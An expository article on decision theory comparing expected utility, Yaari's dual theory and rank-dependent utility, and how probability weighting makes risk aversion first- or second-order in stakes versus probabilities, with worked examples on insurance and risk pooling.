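# Does Probability Weighting Make an AI Agent's Aversion to Rare Catastrophes First-Order?

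## Gambles, utilities and weighted probabilities

In economics and decision theory, risk aversion is a preference for a sure result over a gamble with the same average result. The usual measure is the largest fee an agent (a person, a firm, or a computer program that chooses actions) will pay to avoid a risk. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and otherwise loses nothing. It loses 10 units on average, so a risk-neutral agent will pay at most 10 to avoid it. A risk-averse agent will pay more than 10, and economists call the excess the risk premium.

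An agent can pay that premium for two different reasons. It may count one loss of 1,000 as worse than a thousand losses of 1, or it may treat a 1% chance as if it were larger than 1%. We can't tell which reason applies from a single fee. The difference matters when the gamble changes, e.g. when the same loss becomes a thousand times less likely, and the models below treat the two reasons separately.

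### Four valuations of one gamble

Write a gamble as a list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Its expected value is the plain average:

EV = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

For the risky action this is 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −10.

Expected utility (EU) replaces each outcome by its utility, a number U(xᵢ) for how good the outcome is to the agent, and then averages:

EU = Σ pᵢ U(xᵢ)

Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to answer a puzzle about a lottery that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each further prize adds 1 to the expected value, so it grows without limit, yet people would usually pay no more than about 4 to play. Bernoulli used the logarithm as the utility function, and Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, points out that the lottery's value under this function approaches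 4 as the list of prizes lengthens. The logarithm is concave, meaning that it flattens as wealth rises, so each further unit lost reduces utility more than the one before. Under EU, concave utility is equivalent to risk aversion.

An agent with logarithmic utility and a total wealth of 2,000 gets an expected utility of 0.01 × ln 1,000 + 0.99 × ln 2,000 from the risky action, or about ln 1,986.18. The agent will therefore pay up to 13.82 to avoid the action. If its wealth is 10,000, the same loss is a smaller fraction of what it owns, and the most it will pay drops to 10.53.

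The dual theory (DT), due to the economist Menahem Yaari, leaves the outcomes alone and transforms the probabilities. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and let Pᵢ = p₁ + … + pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or anything worse, with P₀ = 0. A weighting function h is an increasing map from the interval 0 to 1 onto itself, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The valuation is then

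DT = Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Pᵢ₋₁)] xᵢ

Each outcome's weight is the amount by which h rises across that outcome's share of the probability. With two outcomes, the worse one has weight h(p) and the better one has weight 1 − h(p).

A convenient weighting function is h(p) = 2p − p². It turns 0.01 into 0.0199, so a DT agent values the risky action at −19.9 and will accept a sure loss of up to 19.9 to avoid it, nearly twice the expected loss. Since 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)², the function gives the chance that at least one of two independent runs goes wrong when each goes wrong with probability p. The agent therefore values the action as though it would run twice and only the worse result would count. Both runs avoid the loss of 1,000 with probability 0.99² = 0.9801.

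The same reading works for any gamble. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2021), in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability*, define "maxiance" as the expected value of the better of two independent draws minus the mean, and treat it as the counterpart for probabilities of variance for payoffs. The expected values of the better and the worse draw average to the mean, so an agent with h(p) = 2p − p² values every gamble at its mean minus its maxiance. In the running case, the better of two draws is a loss only when both are, which has probability 0.0001. Its expected value is therefore −0.1, and the maxiance, which equals the agent's risk premium, is 9.9.

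Rank-dependent utility (RDU), John Quiggin's model, applies both transformations together:

RDU = Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Pᵢ₋₁)] U(xᵢ)

Rank-dependent utility reduces to expected utility (EU) when h(p) = p and to the dual theory (DT) when U is linear. With h(p) = 2p − p², logarithmic utility and a wealth of 2,000, the largest acceptable fee for removing a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is 27.40. The two distortions roughly multiply. The logarithm makes the loss of 1,000 count like a loss of 1,386 valued at the marginal utility of current wealth, and the weighting makes 1% count like 1.99%.

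| Model | What it transforms | Largest fee at wealth 2,000 | Largest fee at wealth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | nothing | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| EU, logarithmic U | outcomes | 13.82 | 10.53 |
| DT, h(p) = 2p − p² | probabilities | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| RDU, both | outcomes and probabilities | 27.40 | 20.94 |

One reason to use h as well as U is to separate how people feel about chance from how much they like money. Under EU, the utility function captures the whole attitude to risk, which many people find odd at first because utility seems to concern only how much one likes money. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, defends that reaction. He argues that utility should have a meaning before any risk enters, so that the same scale can also be used for welfare comparisons and tax schedules. RDU makes this useful separation possible, he argues,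 by giving the attitude to probability its own function. Someone who holds that utility is only a summary of choices between gambles, as most economists did from the 1950s on, can reject the premise that utility should have a meaning apart from risk.

### Why the weights attach to ranks

Rules that transform each probability on its own, valuing the gamble at Σ w(pᵢ) xᵢ, are simpler than applying h to Pᵢ, and psychologists worked with them for about thirty years. These rules have a defect, which a small change to the running example shows.

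Let w(p) = 2p − p² again, now applied to the probability of each single outcome. Gamble A is the same 1% chance of losing 1,000 as before, and its value is −19.90. Gamble B has a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of losing 999, so it is never worse than A and sometimes better by one unit. But w(0.005) = 0.009975, and two such weights add up to slightly more than w(0.01) = 0.0199, so B's value is −19.94. An agent that follows this rule chooses A over B, and will pay a little to give up B and get A.

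B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. Few decision theorists will accept a model that prefers the dominated gamble. Wakker's 1989 paper shows that the same problem arises for any increasing w other than a straight line. Such a w must somewhere treat two small probabilities differently from their sum, and one can construct a violation of dominance there by moving one outcome towards another until they merge. Dividing by the total weight so that the weights add up to 1 does not help, and Wakker (2025), in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, mentions this repair as a common mistake. With it, A comes to −19.51 and B to −19.55, so the agent still chooses A.

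Cumulative weighting removes the defect. In gamble B, the loss of 1,000 gets a weight of h(0.005) = 0.009975, and the loss of 999 gets the remainder, h(0.01) − h(0.005) = 0.009925. B is worth −19.89, slightly better than A, as it should be. However many outcomes the bad case is split into, their weights sum to h(0.01). In general, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, a strictly increasing weighting function gives every outcome a positive weight, so improving any outcome while leaving the others unchanged must raise the gamble's value.

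In RDU, an outcome's weight depends only on its rank, so the weight stays fixed while the outcome moves and then changes abruptly when the outcome overtakes a neighbor. If the loss of 999 in gamble B grows to 1,001, it becomes the worst outcome and its weight switches from 0.009925 to 0.009975. The gamble's value does not jump when the ranks switch, but the rate at which it falls does. Wakker (1994) calls this sudden change ad hoc and considers it the major weakness of RDU, at best an approximation to what a natural process or a perfect norm would do. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, reject others' complaint that rank dependence is a technical device with no intuitive content. The simplest intuition is probably that an agent may care more about how things go if they go badly, where "badly" is defined by rank.

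### Pessimism, optimism and the inverse-S

The shape of h determines which ranks get extra weight. A concave h represents pessimism because it is steep near 0 and flat near 1, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. With h(p) = 2p − p², the slope is 2 − 2p, so a small probability at the very bottom of the ranking counts double, one in the middle counts at face value, and one at the very top counts for almost nothing. In the extreme case, h jumps to 1 immediately above zero, and the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. It would pay the full 1,000 to avoid a 1% chance of losing it.

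A convex h has the opposite effect and makes the agent an optimist. Under h(p) = p², which is equivalent to valuing a gamble by the better of two independent draws, the 1% loss has a weight of 0.0001, and the agent would give up only 0.1 to avoid it.

Concavity is a stronger condition than risk aversion in the everyday sense. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, separates two notions of risk aversion that coincide under EU. A weakly risk-averse agent always prefers receiving a gamble's mean for certain to taking the gamble. A strongly risk-averse agent also dislikes every mean-preserving spread, which is a change that makes outcomes more extreme without changing their average. A DT agent is weakly risk-averse if h(p) is never below p, and strongly risk-averse only if h is concave throughout. Under RDU, strong risk aversion requires both U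 and h to be concave.

Neither condition fits people very well. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a weighting function that is concave near 0 and convex near 1, a shape now known as the inverse-S. They attribute it to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people respond less to a change in probability the further it is from 0 or 1. A rise from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1 therefore matters more to them than a rise from 0.3 to 0.4. An agent with an inverse-S function overweights rare windfalls as well as rare disasters, which is how the same person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

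One of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations used 156 money managers and the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, the managers chose between a sure $25,000 and a bet that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35; 68% took the sure sum. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points. Under EU, this change should not affect anyone's preference, because it removes the same prize from both options in the same event. Yet 77% preferred the option with the $75,000 prize in the second problem, and 53% chose the sure sum in the first problem and the $75,000 option in the second. The experiment is good evidence that people do not weight probabilities linearly and that they give certainty special weight. It is much weaker evidence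 about how they weight probabilities close to zero. Tversky and Kahneman warn that the weighting function is not well-behaved near its endpoints, and that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

Their full model, cumulative prospect theory, adds a reference point that divides gains from losses and uses a separate weighting function for each. It accumulates probabilities from the worst outcome upward for losses, as with h, and from the best outcome downward for gains.

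### Counting from the best outcome

Many authors accumulate probabilities from the best outcome downward, which often causes confusion. They apply a function r to the chance of getting an outcome or anything better. The two functions describe the same agent whenever r(p) = 1 − h(1 − p), but the translation turns concave curves into convex ones. A pessimist's function is therefore concave in Eeckhoudt and Laeven's paper and convex in Cohen's. An inverse-S curve keeps its shape under either convention. Below, h always applies to probabilities accumulated from the worst outcome upward, so a concave h means pessimism.

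The philosopher Lara Buchak uses r, and we can check the translation on a four-outcome gamble from Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017). Someone must choose between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up that may fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (utility 4, probability 0.5), do very well (utility 6, probability 0.29) or succeed amazingly (utility 7, probability 0.01). The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an EU agent narrowly prefers it. Buchak then supposes r(p) = p². The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its value is therefore 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, well below the stable job's 4.

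For the same agent, h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is again the two-draw function. From worst to best, the four outcomes have weights of 0.36, 0.55, 0.0899 and 0.0001, so failure, which has a probability of 0.2, counts as if its probability were 0.36. The weighted sum of utilities is again 3.10.

### Where the models came from

In 1948, Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta used transformed probabilities to explain choices between gambles, in what Wakker's history calls the first experiment on risky choice. Economists mostly dismissed the analysis as a misunderstanding. When Jagdish Handa published a similar model in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1977, the journal received ten comments pointing out that the model violated stochastic dominance. It printed only Peter Fishburn's. Quiggin, then an unknown master's student in Australia, wrote one of the rejected comments and later published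 a solution in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and Quiggin left academia for a time. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) settled questions about the mathematics with a minor change to the axioms.

Yaari reached rank dependence independently, from a different starting point. Under EU's independence axiom, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third gamble. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, applies this requirement to mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. For example, mixing the probabilities of 0 and 100 equally gives a coin toss for 100, while mixing the payments equally gives 50 for certain. This change moves the curvature from the outcomes to the probabilities, which is why the theory is called "dual".

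Economists mostly used these models to describe behavior. In the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak proposed the rank-dependent formula, renamed risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of how a rational agent may choose. Easwaran calls it formally identical to Quiggin's model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls it a generalization of that model, presumably because Buchak's axioms also yield the agent's probabilities, while Quiggin takes them as given. The two models give the same value to a gamble with known probabilities.

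### "First-order", loosely

Economists also classify risk aversion by how fast the premium shrinks as the risk shrinks. Loosely, an agent's aversion is first-order if the premium shrinks in proportion to the risk, and second-order if it shrinks with the square of the risk. Cutting the risk to a tenth therefore cuts a first-order premium to a tenth and a second-order premium to a hundredth.

"A tenth of the risk" is ambiguous, however. Starting from a 1% chance of losing 1,000, it could mean a 1% chance of losing 100 or a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, but the first gamble has smaller stakes and the second has a smaller probability. So "first-order" has two exact definitions, one for shrinking stakes and one for shrinking probabilities. The second also measures the agent's price in probability instead of units.

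## Small stakes and small probabilities: two meanings of "first-order"

The definition for shrinking stakes came first. In *First order versus second order risk aversion*, Segal and Spivak (1990) start with an agent whose wealth is certain and add a gamble with an average of zero. They multiply every outcome of the gamble by a number t, leave the probabilities alone, and let t fall towards zero, so the risk premium π(t) falls to zero too. If π has a positive slope at t = 0, the premium for a small gamble is roughly proportional to t, and the agent's risk aversion is first-order at that level of wealth. If the slope there is zero but the curve bends upward, the premium is roughly proportional to t², and the risk aversion is second-order.

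### Shrinking the stakes

Suppose a DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² faces a coin toss that wins or loses t. It gives the loss a weight of h(½) = 0.75 and the win the remaining 0.25, so it values the toss at −0.75t + 0.25t = −0.5t. The toss is worth zero on average, so the premium is 0.5t. For a general h, the premium is (2h(½) − 1)t.

The comparison is an EU agent with the utility function U(x) = −e^(−ax), where a measures the curvature of the function. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion because the agent's premium for a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. The premium for the coin toss is (1/a) ln cosh(at), which is close to ½at² when at is small. With a = 0.001, the two agents pay similar premiums at large stakes and very different ones at small stakes.

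| Coin toss for ± t | DT premium, h(p) = 2p − p² | EU premium, a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 434 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

Making the EU agent more risk-averse closes the gap only by making its choices at larger stakes unreasonable. The agent would pay 0.5 to avoid a toss for ±1 if a were about 1.22, but it would then also accept a sure loss of 999.43 to avoid a toss for ±1,000.

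Epstein and Zin (1990), in *‘First-order’ risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle*, give a formula that covers any gamble with two outcomes. The DT premium is kσ, where σ is the gamble's standard deviation, p is the probability of the worse outcome, and

k = (h(p) − p) / √(p(1 − p))

For the coin toss, k is 0.5 and σ is t. For the 1% chance of losing 1,000, k is 0.0995 and σ is 99.5, which gives the same premium of 9.9 as before. An EU agent's premium for a small gamble depends instead on the variance σ², which is far smaller than σ when σ is small. For example, if σ is 0.03, σ² is 0.0009.

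Epstein and Zin apply this difference to a puzzle about the stock market. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned nearly 7% a year after inflation, and debt returned 0.8%. National consumption grew so smoothly over the period that an EU agent with plausible risk aversion would hold shares for a much smaller premium over debt. With first-order preferences, their model can produce a gap of 1.6 percentage points alongside a risk-free rate of about 2.6%. An earlier model by Philippe Weil, with second-order preferences, reached 1.31 points only with a risk-free rate of 21.68%. The first-order model is a clear improvement, but the gap it produces is still far smaller than the historical one.

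The order also determines which favorable bets an agent takes. As Epstein and Zin note, an agent with second-order risk aversion will accept any bet with a positive average payoff if the scale is small enough. Suppose the agent wins 2t or loses t on the coin toss. The EU agent with a = 0.001 accepts the bet whenever t is below about 481. The DT agent values it at −0.75t + 0.25 × 2t = −0.25t and turns it down at every scale, because it needs a win of at least 3t to make up for a loss of t.

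### The kink at certainty

It is tempting to blame the first-order premium on some roughness in h, but 2p − p² is as smooth as a function can be. The roughness is in how the valuation depends on the outcomes. If a coin toss pays x₁ on heads and x₂ on tails, the DT agent with this h values it at

0.75 × min(x₁, x₂) + 0.25 × max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) − ¼|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose x₂ is fixed at zero and x₁ rises from a negative value. Each extra unit of x₁ adds 0.75 to the value while x₁ is the worse outcome, but only 0.25 once x₁ passes zero and becomes the better one. The ranks swap at x₁ = x₂, where the toss gives the same outcome either way and the agent faces no risk. So the valuation has a kink at certainty, and however small the gamble, one outcome lies on each side of the kink.

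The smoothness of h does not remove the kink, because shrinking the stakes leaves the probability of losing at ½. Only the value of h at ½ matters, and it is 0.75 rather than 0.5. The kink disappears for every two-outcome gamble only if h(p) equals p everywhere, which turns RDU back into EU. An inverse-S function equals p where it crosses the diagonal, so an agent with such a function has no first-order premium for a gamble with exactly those odds, but has one for gambles with odds on either side.

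Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, proves the stronger result that an RDU agent with smooth U and smooth, nonlinear h has a kink of this kind at every gamble, including gambles that are already risky. Suppose there is a 50% chance of winning 1,000, and otherwise a second coin toss pays plus or minus t. With h(p) = 2p − p², the loss of t has a weight of 0.4375 and the gain has a weight of 0.3125. Adding the toss therefore costs the DT agent 0.125t, a first-order amount, although the agent was never close to certainty.

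EU can produce first-order risk aversion too, but only at a kink in the utility function. If each unit lost from current wealth counts double, a toss for ±t has the same value as a sure loss of 0.25t. Epstein and Zin point out that an increasing, concave utility function has at most countably many kinks, so an EU agent is second-order at nearly every level of wealth if its utility curves there. Segal and Spivak (1997), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, later generalized the connection using an agent's local utility functions, which approximate its valuation near a given gamble as if it followed EU there. They show that first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a certain lack of smoothness in some of these functions.

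### Full insurance at an unfair price

The best-known consequence concerns insurance. Insurers charge more than the expected payout, and the excess is called the loading. Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that if the loading is positive, an EU agent with smooth, concave utility who can choose how much cover to buy will never buy full cover.

The EU agent from earlier has logarithmic utility, a wealth of 2,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. With a loading of 20%, full cover costs 12. The agent would pay up to 13.82 for it if the only alternative were no cover. But if it can choose any amount of cover, it insures only about 665 of the 1,000.

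If an agent with full cover gives up the last 10 units, it saves 0.02 in loading. In exchange it faces a 1% chance of losing 10, for which its risk premium is only about 0.00025, so the trade is worthwhile. The saving is proportional to the amount of cover given up, while the risk premium grows with the square of that amount, so some reduction from full cover is always worthwhile, however small the loading.

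For the DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p², the same 1% chance of losing 10 has a risk premium of 0.099, so it keeps the cover. It buys full insurance as long as the price per unit of cover is below h(0.01) = 0.0199, which is a loading of 99%. Above that price, it buys none. An RDU agent that combines this h with logarithmic utility has the same threshold for full cover, but reduces its cover gradually as the price rises above it.

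By contrast, Machina shows that an EU agent with a single kink in its utility function buys full cover, from a given position, at exactly one unfair price, the one that leaves its insured wealth at the kink. At any other unfair price it buys only partial cover. Since people seem to buy full cover at many levels of wealth and many prices, this is an argument for RDU. Machina also gives an argument against it. Many policies exclude events such as war, and the payoffs in those events create more places where ranks can swap. As an RDU agent gets richer, the amount of insurance it buys could then rise, fall and rise again, even with smooth U and h.

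Corcos, Pannequin and Montmarquette (2017) found an all-or-nothing pattern in data from an insurance experiment. When the price was above the expected payout, risk-averse subjects kept buying full cover instead of switching to partial cover. This fits first-order risk aversion, and the DT agent in particular, though Corcos et al. also interpret it as a sign that people respond little to price.

Insurance purchases outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because buyers rarely know the odds. An EU agent that thinks a loss is twice as likely as the insurer does may well buy full cover at a loaded price. Machina also notes that people often refuse insurance that a government subsidizes to below the fair price. No risk-averse agent that agrees with the insurer about the odds should refuse it, whether its risk aversion is first-order or second-order. Differences in belief could explain both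 the full cover and the refusals, and Machina suggests that this may be the simpler explanation.

### Which order do people show?

In *Observing Different Orders of Risk Aversion*, Loomes and Segal (1994) used Segal and Spivak's definition to test the order directly in an experiment. A significant proportion of subjects showed each order, so neither EU with a smooth utility function nor RDU describes everyone.

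They also split first-order behavior into two classes, one containing RDU and the other containing disappointment aversion. In disappointment aversion, a model by Faruk Gul, the agent gives extra weight to every outcome below the gamble's certainty equivalent (the sure amount the agent considers as good as the gamble). They found only the RDU class among the subjects.

Both models produce a first-order premium for a small gamble added to a sure amount, but they differ when the agent already faces another risk. In the earlier example, the agent has a 50% chance of winning 1,000 and otherwise faces a toss for ±t. In Gul's model, both results of the toss are disappointing and get the same extra weight, so they cancel out and, with linear utility, the toss costs the agent nothing. In RDU, the two results have different ranks and therefore different weights, which produces the cost of 0.125t.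 Loomes and Segal developed a definition for cases like this one, where the agent faces the small gamble only if some event occurs. Machina calls the resulting attitude first-order conditional risk aversion.

However, tests of order are limited because the definition concerns what happens as t approaches zero, while an experimenter can use only a finite number of stakes. Machina notes that no finite set of choices between pairs of gambles can establish a kink, since a smooth utility function with a very sharp bend would fit the same choices. Asking subjects to pick the best point along a continuous range, as a buyer of insurance does, gives more information. So Loomes and Segal's result is best read as evidence about which order better describes people at the stakes they faced.

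### Shrinking the probabilities

So far the probabilities have stayed fixed. Eeckhoudt and Laeven instead fix the outcomes and make the probability at risk small. They compare three gambles.

Gamble C loses s with probability p₀ and wins s otherwise. With s = 1,000 and p₀ = ½, it is the earlier coin toss.

Gamble D moves probability ε from each of C's two outcomes to an outcome of zero. With ε = 0.1, D gives a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.4, a gain of 1,000 with probability 0.4, and zero with probability 0.2. D has the same mean as C but is less spread out, so a strongly risk-averse agent prefers D.

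Gamble C(μ) is C with better odds. It loses s with probability p₀ − μ and wins s with probability 1 − p₀ + μ. As μ rises from zero, C(μ) becomes more attractive. The probability premium is the value of μ at which the agent is indifferent between C(μ) and D. It measures how much the odds must improve for the agent to accept the wider spread.

John Pratt defined a probability premium in 1964 for the special case p₀ = ε = ½, where D is a sure payment of zero. Eeckhoudt and Laeven's version allows ε to be arbitrarily small, which makes it possible to define order. An agent is first-order averse to probability at a given wealth and p₀ if the slope of μ with respect to ε is positive at ε = 0. It is second-order averse if, at ε = 0, the slope is zero and the second derivative is positive. The loss probability p₀ stays fixed, and only the probability moved to the middle outcome shrinks.

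For s = 1,000 and p₀ = ½, the same two agents as in the first table, and an RDU agent that combines the EU agent's utility with the DT agent's weighting, have these probability premiums:

| Probability moved from each end (ε) | EU, a = 0.001 | DT, h(p) = 2p − p² | RDU, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0462 | 0.0099 | 0.0534 |
| 0.01 | 0.00462 | 0.0001 | 0.0047 |
| 0.001 | 0.000462 | 0.000001 | 0.000463 |

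For small probabilities, the EU agent's premium is first-order and the DT agent's is second-order, the reverse of the result for small stakes. Each tenfold cut in ε reduces the EU agent's premium to a tenth and the DT agent's to about a hundredth. EU is linear in probabilities and DT is linear in outcomes, so each model is first-order in the dimension it leaves untransformed. The RDU agent is first-order in both dimensions, and its probability premium approaches the EU agent's as ε shrinks.

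| Model | Attitude to risk (small stakes) | Attitude to probability (small ε) |
|---|---|---|
| EU with smooth, curved U | second-order | first-order |
| DT with smooth, curved h | first-order | second-order |
| RDU with both | usually first-order | usually first-order |

The second row assumes that h is smooth. Where h has a kink, a DT agent's attitude to probability is first-order. Eeckhoudt and Laeven's example is the weighting function behind conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the outcomes in a chosen worst fraction of cases.

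The definition matters when the agent chooses between D and a version of C in which the loss is less likely by mε, for some fixed share m. Eeckhoudt and Laeven prove that a second-order agent takes the improved C for any positive m, as long as ε is small enough. A first-order agent still prefers D if m is small. The EU agent in the table switches to the improved C at m = 0.462 at every scale, so it accepts the wider spread only if the probability of the loss falls by at least 46% of the probability moved.

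### Sharing a risk with a worse partner

Eeckhoudt and Laeven use a pooling example to do for probability what Mossin's theorem does for stakes. Two people each face a small chance of losing 1,000 and agree to split any loss equally. Assume for simplicity that the two losses never happen together. (If they are independent, the difference is negligible when both are rare.) Each person then swaps a small chance of losing 1,000 for about twice the chance of losing 500. If the two are equally likely to have a loss, the swap leaves the average loss unchanged and reduces the spread, so any strongly risk-averse agent accepts it.

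If the partner's loss is more likely than the agent's own, pooling raises the agent's expected loss, so the agent has to decide whether the smaller maximum loss is worth that increase.

For the EU agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 2,000, a loss of 500 is about 0.415 times as bad as a loss of 1,000. It will therefore share with a partner whose loss is up to 41% more likely than its own. This limit is the same whether the agent's own chance of a loss is 1%, 0.1% or one in a million.

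The DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² is much less willing to share risk with a riskier partner. When its own chance of a loss is 1%, it accepts a partner whose loss is up to about 1% more likely, e.g. 1.01%. When its own chance is 0.1%, the limit drops to about 0.1%. For any given percentage difference between the partners, there is a probability below which the agent would rather carry its risk alone. The RDU agent with both functions accepts a partner whose loss is up to 43% more likely in the first case and 41% in the second, nearly the same as under EU.

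The DT agent will pay almost double the expected loss for full insurance, because insurance removes the loss altogether and this h nearly doubles the weight of a small chance of loss. The agent will pay next to nothing extra to share the same risk. Pooling halves the loss but makes it about twice as likely, and h nearly doubles the weight of that larger chance too. Since h scales both chances by about the same factor, it barely affects the comparison between them, and with linear utility half the loss at twice the probability is hardly any better than the original.

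## Whether utility or weighting produces the first-order attitude

The probability premiums for gambles C and D came from one utility function and one weighting function. Eeckhoudt and Laeven derive the orders for general functions, splitting an RDU agent's premium into a part due to utility and a part due to weighting.

### The premium under the dual theory

As before, C loses s with probability p₀ and wins s otherwise, D moves probability ε from each outcome to zero, and C(μ) cuts the probability of the loss by μ. A DT agent with wealth w gives the loss in C(μ) a weight of h(p₀ − μ), so it values C(μ) at

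w + s[1 − 2h(p₀ − μ)]

In D, the loss has weight h(p₀ − ε) and the win has weight 1 − h(p₀ + ε), so D is worth

w + s[1 − h(p₀ − ε) − h(p₀ + ε)]

The probability premium is the μ that makes the two values equal. Both w and s cancel, which leaves

h(p₀ − μ) = ½[h(p₀ − ε) + h(p₀ + ε)]

If h is concave, the average on the right lies below h(p₀), so μ has to be positive. To see how large it is, approximate h near p₀ by a quadratic (a Taylor expansion), h(p₀ ± ε) ≈ h ± εh′ + ½ε²h″, where h, h′ and h″ are the value, slope and second derivative at p₀. The terms in ε cancel in the average because one is positive and the other negative, and only h + ½ε²h″ remains. The left side is about h − μh′. Therefore

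μ ≈ −½ε² h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)

DT is second-order because of that cancellation, which requires h to have the same slope on both sides of p₀. If h had a kink at p₀, a first-order part would remain, as in the CVaR example.

The ratio −h″/h′ measures how sharply h bends at p₀. For h(p) = 2p − p² it equals 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at p₀ = ½, so the premium there is about ε². With ε = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.01, and the exact premium is 0.0099.

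For an inverse-S function, the ratio changes sign. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, work it out for a function that Drazen Prelec proposed and that many experimenters use:

h(p) = 1 − exp(−(−ln(1 − p))^α), with α between 0 and 1

The ratio is positive when p is below 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) and negative when p is above it. With α = 0.65, the ratio is about 4.2 at p₀ = 0.1, 0.49 at p₀ = 0.5 and −3.6 at p₀ = 0.9. A DT agent with this function is therefore probability-averse at the first two points and probability-seeking at the third, but its attitude is second-order at all three.

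### Adding curved utility

An RDU agent applies the same weights to utilities. Write d(s) = U(w) − U(w − s) for the disutility of losing s, and g(s) = U(w + s) − U(w) for the utility of winning it. The condition for indifference becomes

h(p₀ − μ) = [d(s) h(p₀ − ε) + g(s) h(p₀ + ε)] / [d(s) + g(s)]

The plain average has turned into a weighted one. If U is concave, losing s hurts more than winning s helps, so d(s) is larger than g(s) and the lower value, h(p₀ − ε), counts for more. The terms in ε then no longer cancel. As ε shrinks,

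μ/ε → [d(s) − g(s)] / [d(s) + g(s)]

The slope h′(p₀) multiplies both sides of the condition, so it drops out of the limit. When s is small as well, this fraction is close to −½sU″/U′, and adding the DT term gives Eeckhoudt and Laeven's approximation for RDU:

μ ≈ −½εs U″(w)/U′(w) − ½ε² h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)

The first term contains only utility and is proportional to ε. The second contains only weighting and is proportional to ε².

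Eeckhoudt and Laeven's Theorem 5.1 states this result. If U and h are twice continuously differentiable with positive slopes, a DT agent has a second-order attitude to probability wherever h″ is not zero, and an EU or RDU agent has a first-order attitude wherever U″ is not zero. The theorem holds for "almost every" payoff size. This qualification matters for utility functions that are concave in some places and convex in others, because d(s) and g(s) may then be equal at a particular s. Their proof relies on the small-payoff approximation, whose error does not vanish when only ε shrinks. The limit for μ/ε above fills that gap because it holds for payoffs of any size.

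When s = 1,000, the approximation gives a premium of 0.5ε for the EU agent with constant absolute risk aversion a = 0.001, while the limit is 0.462ε. This agent switched from D to the improved C at the limit value.

A weighting function that favors risk does little to offset the utility term when ε is small. If the same agent uses Prelec's function with α = 0.65 at p₀ = 0.9, where the function is strongly convex, the premium at ε = 0.01 falls only from 0.00462 to 0.00448.

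An attitude is first-order because of how the premium behaves as ε goes to zero, however, and the weighting term can be larger at probabilities that matter in practice. Suppose a = 0.001, h(p) = 2p − p², p₀ = ½ and the payoff is 10. The utility term is 0.005ε and the weighting term is ε². The weighting term is twenty times as large at ε = 0.1, the two are equal at ε = 0.005, and the utility term is fifty times as large at ε = 0.0001. Someone who measured this agent's premium only at the larger probabilities would classify it as second-order.

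Eeckhoudt and Laeven prove that one RDU agent's probability premium is at least as large as another's for every wealth, payoff and probability if and only if its −U″/U′ and −h″/h′ are both at least as large everywhere. An agent with more sharply curved utility but milder pessimism than another therefore has a higher premium for some gambles and a lower one for others.

Two cases fall outside the theorem. In the first, utility consists of straight lines that meet at a kink. If each unit lost from current wealth counts double, d(s) is 2s and g(s) is s, so μ/ε tends to 1/3 for every payoff. The attitude is first-order even though U″ is zero on both sides of the kink. "Linear" in the theorem therefore has to mean a single straight line across all outcomes.

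The second case is cumulative prospect theory, which has separate weighting functions for gains and losses. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, note that weighting changes how the probability premium relates to other measures of risk aversion in this model. Weighting can also change the order of the attitude. Suppose utility is linear, the loss function has a slope of 1.2 at p₀, and the gain function has a slope of 0.8 at 1 − p₀. Repeating the derivation gives a limit of (1.2 − 0.8)/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 for μ/ε. Because this limit is not zero, the attitude is first-order, even though utility is linear and both weighting functions are smooth. This requires a gamble with both gains and losses, since otherwise only one of the functions applies.

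### Variance and maxiance

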